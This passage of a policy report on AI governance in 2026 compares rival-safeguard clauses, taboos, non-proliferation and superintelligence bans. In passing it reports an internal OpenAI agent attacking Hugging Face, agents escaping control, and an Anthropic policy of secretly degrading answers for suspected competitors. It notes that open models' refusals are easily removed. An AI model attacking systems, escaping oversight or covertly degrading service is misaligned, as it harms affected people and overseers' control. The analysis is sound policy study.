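Followers can weaken restraint among the leaders more directly, through the leaders' own safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute GovAI, examined the thirteen safety policies that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025. At least six suggested that a company might accept weaker safeguards if a rival's model were already as dangerous.

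The clause was clearest in Anthropic's policy, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The first version of the policy, in 2023, had allowed lower safeguards only in an "extreme emergency". OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

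The other companies' wording was vaguer. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful act, while Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other available tools. Google DeepMind had said its precautions might depend on what others did, but removed that line in September 2025. It kept a clause allowing weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones. Companies revise these policies often, so any of these clauses may have changed since.

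The clauses apply the idea of marginal risk, and they spare a company from using safeguards that would protect few people. But when several companies have such a clause, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 per cent. If the first company promises only to remain better than the rival, it could drop to 61 per cent. If the rival publishes an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, almost any level of protection would be better.

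Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could apply its clause reliably, because it would have to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work, which companies find hard even for their own models. They also point out that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives suicidal people bad advice adds to the harm, however bad the first one is. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers.

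The argument for the clauses also applies only to misuse. If Moonshot fails to control its agents, OpenAI's agents do not become any less likely to break out. A company that relaxed its internal monitoring because a rival had none would add the danger from its own agents to the danger from its rival's.

SB 53 probably does not close this gap. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide how strict their safeguards are, so a developer could include such a clause and still comply. Amodei's proposed law would be harder to evade, because a regulator could block a dangerous model regardless of what the developer's rivals were doing.

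### What a taboo on the leaders would condemn

Such a taboo would most naturally forbid what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this. But he also describes a broad spectrum between that and the routine work that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter data. This makes the taboo harder to apply than the nuclear one, because a country has either used an atomic bomb or it hasn't.

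A waiting period gives people a specific violation to condemn. The 60-day length is arbitrary, but an evaluator inside the company could tell whether its researchers had started using a new model on day 59. The taboo could also cover keeping evaluators out, hiding an incident from them, or training a new model after the company's own assessment had found the risk unacceptable. Employees could refuse to do any of these things or could report them, and more than a thousand employees have already signed a letter.

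Moonshot broke none of these rules when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal who used the model to attack a hospital would not break them either, nor would an army that secretly trained an equivalent model without advancing the frontier. Such a taboo would also do nothing about dangerous models that people have already downloaded.

The taboo would affect a follower only once that follower had caught up. If the American companies slowed down for a year and Moonshot overtook them, Moonshot would be closest to full recursive self-improvement, and the taboo ought to apply to it most of all. But the pressure to observe the taboo would come largely from American employees, investors and officials, who have much less influence over a company in Beijing.

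## Non-proliferation proposals, which bind followers and open releases

If the danger lies with followers and open releases, the obvious response is a rule against spreading dangerous abilities. Nearly every country accepts such a rule for nuclear weapons, and people who want one for AI have borrowed its name, *non-proliferation*. Such a rule lets the leading developers build dangerous models as long as nobody else gets them.

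### Terrorists and great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known plan is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It proposes indefinitely denying terrorists and other "rogue actors" access to AI that could help them cause mass casualties.

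Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the plan's three parts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments would track advanced chips so that no such group could quietly collect enough. Developers would lock down the weights of any model that could help with a catastrophic attack, which rules out publishing them. They would also add safeguards to closed models to keep those models from helping attackers.

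Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect non-proliferation to stop a great power, which could build a frontier model or steal one. For the leading states they propose *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a form of deterrence modelled on the cold-war threat of mutual nuclear destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and could go as far as bombing data centres. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

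This plan allows China, like the United States, to have dangerous models, but keeps them from terrorists. Neither country may make a bid for dominance.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that threats of sabotage could lead to war. If developers learned to protect their data centres against hackers, a missile attack might be the only threat a rival state could still make. Deterrence also works only against deliberate acts. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so no threat from a rival state would have prevented that attack.

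The chip controls also have a gap. They could stop a terrorist group from training a frontier model or running thousands of agents. But getting advice from an already published model takes far less computing power, so the plan's protection against misuse depends mostly on nobody publishing such a model.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

After Kimi K3 was released, reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never asked for one, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He then described two fears.

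His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That government could use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people more deeply than ever. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, whichever country they come from. But he says banning American businesses from using them would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

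| Measure Amodei supports | Fear it mainly addresses | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling | An authoritarian lead | Chinese developers and their suppliers |
| Action against industrial-scale distillation | An authoritarian lead | Developers that copy closed models |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | Misuse and alignment problems | Every developer of a sufficiently capable model |

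Only the measures on chips and distillation single out followers. Amodei argues that China makes few advanced chips and so cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the leaders, but not past them. He would use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that may make them safer. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to them because biological weapons threaten it too.

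Amodei is more afraid of a follower becoming the leader, which publishing weights neither causes nor prevents. A Chinese company could overtake the Americans with a model it never publishes. If it did publish its best model, American companies could download it the same day, which would reduce China's lead. Open releases might help China indirectly by winning customers and outside contributors, but a ban on open releases would not affect Amodei's secret army model.

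Chinese models have so far come close to American ones without passing them, as he predicts. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks despite the chip controls, so the controls have not stopped dangerous abilities from spreading.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replied to Amodei's September essay in *The Race to What* (2026). He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. China might lead in factory robots while the United States had better military software, and which country has the best model could change within a month. An army of drones also needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines.

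Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the essay, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese state. Amodei also wrote that Chinese projects would run "alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", even though OpenAI's failure to prevent them had partly prompted the essay he was writing.

Pursuing an overwhelming American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to building an AI that matches people at most tasks.

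His objection is strong if AI progresses at roughly its usual speed, because a lead of a few months would then rarely decide a war. It is weaker if AI speeds up research so much that a few months bring decades of progress, as Kokotajlo thought possible. But a government would also be least likely to keep control of its systems in that case, so Amodei still has to explain why the Chinese state would be the one to benefit.

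### The industry letter in defence of open weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and 19 other organisations published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

Much of the signatories' case is economic. A hospital or a small company can adapt an open model to its own needs without paying frontier-model prices for every task, and no supplier can lock it in. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defend ordinary distillation but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

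The signatories also argue that openness makes people safer. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. With open models, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

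The attack on Hugging Face earlier that month supports several of these points, since a secret closed model caused the damage and an open one helped the victim investigate, but it is only one case. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology.

The signatories' comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. The owner of a web server wants its flaws repaired and usually installs the fix. But if someone finds a way to make a model help with a weapon, the people who most need to install the fix are those who want that help, and they can keep the old version.

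Andy Konwinski makes a different argument for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the danger of biological weapons seriously, but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy, dropped after criticism, that let the company secretly worsen its model's answers for users who appeared to be training a competing AI. Konwinski thinks the real mistake was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find and correct mistakes. He proposes a well-funded public research centre that would do frontier research openly.

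Published weights limit the leaders' power over their customers. They have less effect on who controls the frontier, because a university with an older model still lacks the billions of dollars needed to train the next one. Konwinski recognizes this too, so he asks for computing power and money as well as openness.

### Using the lag to adapt

Toner accepts most of the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* but disagrees with its remedy. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new disease, that some people will try, and that society is not ready.

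Her main point is that misuse gets harder to prevent as training gets cheaper. A government can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to stop misuse it has to keep a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make smallpox, away from everybody, and more people can afford that ability each year.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become both more intrusive and less effective.

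Toner would instead treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", much like the preparation window. Governments would use it to help power companies improve their security and to build defences against disease. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also reduce the harm done by the AI that does spread.

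Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They call non-proliferation brittle because, if it is the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it everywhere at once. They also fear that a government that began by restricting a few models would soon have to control what researchers publish. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their own remedy needs many agencies to work competently, and that the US government has a poor record of this.

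Toner supports restrictions that cause short delays, because the delays give defenders more time. If costs fall at the older rate, a group with a hundredth of the first developer's budget could train an equivalent model after about three and a half years. Without a ban on publication, it might download one after six months. The ban would give defenders about three extra years, or 15 months if costs now fall twice as fast. Either is a lot of time for a country that is stockpiling masks and improving ventilation.

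But a single developer that published such a model would end the delay for everyone.

Toner says that many supporters of non-proliferation, when she presses them, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. She thinks they would be more convincing if they said so. She acknowledges two limits to her argument. Adaptation may fail if AI improves so fast that several new threats arrive together, and the argument does not cover loss of control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. So she could consistently oppose permanent controls on followers and still support strict rules for the leaders.

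### The nuclear treaty as a model

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the five permitted states had. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

In return, these countries get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament. Article VI requires all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

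Many countries without nuclear weapons think the five have broken this promise. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and about 70,000 in 1986. It still has about 12,000, and all five states are modernising theirs. India never joined the treaty. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, published a defence of them titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

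Yet the unequal treaty has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Most countries keep to the treaty partly because they don't want their neighbours to build a bomb. So a two-tier rule for AI would not fail just because it was unfair.

The nuclear comparison fits AI chips best. A few companies make the most advanced chips, frontier developers need huge numbers of them, and governments can count them, much as inspectors count centrifuges. The comparison fits model weights badly. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them in hours, so a single breach can spread them worldwide.

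AI developers also have no obvious date on which to be divided into classes. The nuclear treaty classed countries by whether they had set off a nuclear explosion, which other countries could detect, and the privileged group has not changed since. If an AI treaty had classed developers in June 2026 by whether their models matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, Moonshot would have been left out of the privileged group and would have reached that level by October.

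The nuclear treaty's founders also gave the main rivals of the time the same status. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise puts the United States and China in the same class, but Amodei's chip controls would keep China permanently behind. China would have to accept a lower status than it has under the nuclear treaty, even though it is only a few months behind in AI.

The leading AI companies are still increasing their capabilities, while they would ask followers to stop at a fixed level. The nuclear powers did something similar for nearly two decades after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but extra warheads added little to what they could already do to a country that had none. Each new generation of AI may bring new abilities, which its developer can sell. A serious AI version of the treaty's Article VI would have to limit what the leaders build. Amodei's proposals for slowing the frontier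 would partly do this, but he wants the American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

Followers would also need an equivalent of civilian nuclear technology. The leaders could offer paid access to closed models, but they can withdraw that access, and Anthropic does not offer its service in China. A foreign hospital that depended on Fable 5 when export controls suspended it that summer would have had good reason to prefer a model it could run on its own machines.

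Finally, the nuclear treaty binds governments, which own the weapons. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) observes that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. A state that signed an AI treaty would also have to control private companies that would profit from breaking it.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials share some of the worry about followers, though they see their own companies both as suppliers of AI and as a possible source of danger. On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of the technologies on one list and require a licence to export those on another.

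The export ban would cover AI tools for generating malicious code. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that such tools could harm China and humanity in general if "non-state actors" obtained them. The spokesperson also said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and of people losing control of it (Xie and Huang 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Much of this resembles the position of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

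The licence requirement would apply to a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train (the same figure as in California's SB 53), has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The controls would not cover technology that a company has already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which a company could use almost as soon as it applied.

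*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article for a Chinese magazine, applies the controls to particular models. Kimi K3 is above the two-trillion limit, but the controls would have no real effect on it because its weights are public and anybody abroad could go on downloading them. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the Chinese company Baidu, is also above the limit and would get no exemption, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's machines.

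This is backwards for someone worried about misuse, but it makes more sense as a policy for keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands. Rong links the draft to Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion before Beijing blocked the deal. Publishing a model's weights gives nobody exclusive ownership, and it attracts foreign users to Chinese technology.

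Chinese experts quoted in the state press mostly approve of the export controls. A senior engineer at a state-linked institute told China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) that the draft struck a better balance between innovation and security. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said China needs such controls because it now exports technology as well as importing it. State newspapers seldom print criticism of a new policy, so these comments are weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private.

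The exemption may not last. Reuters reported in July that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that China might come to see the strongest open models as too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026). But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the public consultation on the draft was still open.

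Beijing is much more hostile to American restrictions. When Washington told its civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry credited Chinese progress to long-term research and investment. It also called for using the two governments' new AI dialogue, so it objects more to the United States imposing rules on China than to discussing rules.

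### The charge of self-interest

Almost everyone in this debate would profit from the rule they support. Nvidia sells more chips whenever another company trains or runs a model, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed it.

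OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which stood to gain most from a crackdown, did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days. That was surprising given their income from closed models, but both also publish some open models and may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

Anthropic did not sign. It earns its money from closed models, and in July it was preparing to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* in Axios. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused it of using safety to defend its business. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, and chip controls would hold back competitors that charge much less. Critics also find it odd that the company complains about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

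However, Amodei opposed the ban that would have helped Anthropic most directly, and acknowledged that it would have shielded American AI companies from competition. He also supports compulsory tests for closed models, including Anthropic's. In any case, a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, and whether a model helps people make a virus can be tested in a laboratory.

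Motives matter more for a taboo than for a law, because a taboo works only if people sincerely condemn the act. In Tannenwald's history, much of the pressure for the nuclear taboo came from protest movements and countries without the weapons, often against the wishes of American leaders. The Soviet Union also campaigned against the bomb, out of obvious self-interest, while it was far behind. This did not ruin the taboo, because many people with nothing to gain agreed. A taboo on open releases would instead start with the strongest companies asking weaker ones to feel ashamed of releasing their models.

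Chinese developers would almost certainly reject a taboo on all followers, and so would most countries that rely on open models. They could reasonably see it as an attempt to protect a lead. A narrower taboo has a better chance of being accepted. It would condemn anyone who publishes a model that independent tests have shown could help a small group start a pandemic. China and India would suffer from a pandemic as much as the United States, and the Chinese government already says it fears what non-state actors might do with AI.

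Even that rule would barely constrain OpenAI and Anthropic, since they do not publish their best models anyway. To be believed, they would have to accept a limit that hurts them, such as holding off on training a more dangerous model while everyone else waits for defences. They would also have to let scientists in other countries use the restricted models for vaccines and other defensive work. Otherwise, Moonshot could answer that the American companies had banned only what they did not want to do.

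## Draft bans on superintelligence, which bind every developer

A rule that applies only to leaders or only to followers needs a list of who belongs to each group. Moonshot's progress between June and October 2026 shows how quickly such a list can go out of date. Another kind of rule forbids all developers from building a certain type of system, regardless of who is ahead.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

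In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. One signatory explained in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

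Neither condition is close to being met. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64 per cent wanted proof before anyone develops superhuman AI and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. These results show support for waiting, but the second condition requires strong support for going ahead.

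The Statement could help create a taboo, because it is short and people with very different politics have signed it. It could not serve as a law, because it doesn't define superintelligence or specify who would decide whether scientists agree. A government that wanted to follow it would not know which training run to stop.

### A draft agreement with numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has tried to supply the missing details. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty with fifteen articles. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft limits the computation that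 developers may use for training:

| Computing operations used for training | Rule for a new model |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban's upper limit on training compute is very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and California's SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ to train a model. The ban would therefore stop many followers, as well as the leaders, from training their next models.

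To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to register every large group of AI chips and move it into a monitored facility. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

Existing models would remain in use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights. The draft limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations. But removing a model's refusals takes far fewer than 10²², so the agreement would do little to prevent misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other open model that people have already downloaded.

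They argue that a ban should bind everyone because a superintelligence would threaten the whole world, whoever built it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A rule that bound only the current leaders would therefore just let others take the lead.

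Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a system that was dangerous just to run. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. By September 2026 Amodei believed AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. If he is right, inspectors would also have to check what the permitted models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than checking whether anyone was training a new one.

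### Why the limit would have to fall

Like SB 53's threshold, a fixed limit affects the leaders first. As training becomes more efficient, followers can reach the same abilities without crossing it.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ a year from now. The draft would stop a leader from training it this year but allow a follower to train it next year, with the inspectors' approval. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

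| Years after the start | Limit needed | Time to reach it with 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After a little more than four years, the limit would reach 10²², below which the draft requires no permission. Anyone with half a million dollars' worth of unmonitored chips could then train a forbidden model in about a week. The limit is already out of date by this measure, since Scher and colleagues based it on mid-2025 methods. If efficiency has improved at the same rate since then, a limit of about 2.3 × 10²³ would have been equally strict in December 2026.

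Efficiency may also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery would bring almost two years of the efficiency gains in the table at once, perhaps with little warning.

For this reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Monitoring the people who do this work would be possible, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. The research ban would be particularly hard on followers such as Z.ai, which is short of chips and competes partly by finding ways to do more with fewer of them.

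### Compulsory testing of every capable model

A much weaker universal rule would let everyone build powerful models but require tests before release. Anthropic's July statement supports such a rule for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

A test before release would not cover an internal model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, so the rule would also need to require assessments before internal use, as Amodei proposed in November.

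If a closed American model failed a test, the US government could block its release until the company fixed it, but only if Congress had passed a law allowing this. If a model from Moonshot failed an American test, the government could bar American companies from using or hosting it and could pressure Moonshot with sanctions or chip controls, but it could not order Moonshot to keep the weights private. A ban on use would also be expensive for American businesses. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

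Only the Chinese government could reliably stop Moonshot, so universal testing needs an agreement under which each government blocks its own companies from releasing models that fail the tests. China's draft export controls would instead license new open-source releases automatically.

Once a model's weights are public, a failed test is useful for little more than showing defenders what to prepare for. About a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the British institute reported that the model could attack networks as well as Mythos 5. Even if a rule had counted this as a failure, it would have had little effect by then.

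A passing test result can also go out of date. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts by itself. If someone writes better software of this kind a year later, any developer can test its model again, but only the developer of a closed model can withdraw it.

### What governments had done by December 2026

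No government had adopted a ban on superintelligence or a universal testing rule. Three diplomatic efforts that autumn did cover both leaders and followers.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned the next meeting for November. Amodei applauded the hotline, and Scher and colleagues had listed one among the steps governments could take immediately. The hotline might help if one country's agents attacked a company in the other, but it does not limit what either country builds.

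On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral are all based in G20 countries, so the compact could reach nearly every important developer. But Burnham has so far only asked companies to be transparent, and has not proposed penalties.

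A week earlier, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must also be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

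| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Agreed | The two governments, but no developer |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | G20 governments, and developers if those governments pass laws |
| UN framework | Requested within a year | Countries that accept it, and developers through their laws |
| MIRI's draft agreement | No government has adopted it | All developers in member countries, and outsiders through chip controls and the threat of force |

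### Enforcement and secret projects

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues agree that no government was ready to sign their draft in 2025, but they think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because governments already take strict precautions against nuclear and other accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

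They also argue that the technical part is feasible. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. This level of detection may be good enough at first, since a centre that small would take months to reach 10²⁴ operations. Missing small centres would become a serious weakness if researchers secretly kept making training more efficient.

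The draft tries to counter secret projects by offering asylum to whistleblowers and allowing inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. But an executive council has to approve each inspection unanimously, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would have to rely on their spies and the permanent monitoring of registered chips to catch each other's secret projects.

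If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage or bomb the data centres of any country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. Under the draft, the other members should not treat this as aggression. A country with nuclear weapons might not accept that. The threat is more believable against a small follower than against either of the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, so the ban would apply to every country but be enforced unequally.

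### Lost benefits and vague definitions

A long halt would also delay or prevent useful inventions. Scher and colleagues admit this and expect that the halt might last decades. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI for uses such as drug discovery. That would preserve many present benefits, but patients would miss treatments that a more capable general model might have found. Amodei values those future benefits highly and thinks companies can build AI safely. He and Scher's group therefore disagree mainly about how likely a disaster is, and a better-drafted treaty would not settle that.

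His other reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is an argument against a halt that only democracies observe, but a ban that also stopped China would address his concern if the inspections worked.

The draft's numerical limits are much clearer than its definition of superintelligence, but they don't measure a model's abilities. They forbid many harmless models and might allow a dangerous one that was trained very efficiently. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but say that nobody can confidently predict them before training a model.

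The United States and China have not yet agreed on basic terms. Before the September summit, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Afterwards the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese government's text still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Under the American usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover all AI, including simple tools such as spelling checkers.

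### Who would bear the cost of an equal rule

A rule with the same wording for everyone avoids the most obvious complaint against the nuclear treaty, that it lets some countries build what others may not. But developers start from different positions, so they would give up different things under the same limit.

The leaders would lose their chance to build the next model, and much of what investors have paid for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. The draft would partly preserve that lead, though, because companies could go on running and selling the models they already have. OpenAI would keep its Astra models, while a new Indian company could not train even an equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 unless it found a way to do so with a third of the computation DeepSeek used. Followers would give up the chance to catch up, perhaps for decades.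 The agreement would divide developers into two classes according to what they had built by its date, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below existing levels, because it made the naval powers scrap warships they already had. Their draft does not require anyone to scrap a model. Such a requirement would put closed developers on a more equal footing, but it would not work for open models, because people would keep their copies. The availability of open models also makes the freeze less unfair, since the Indian company could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and build products on it.

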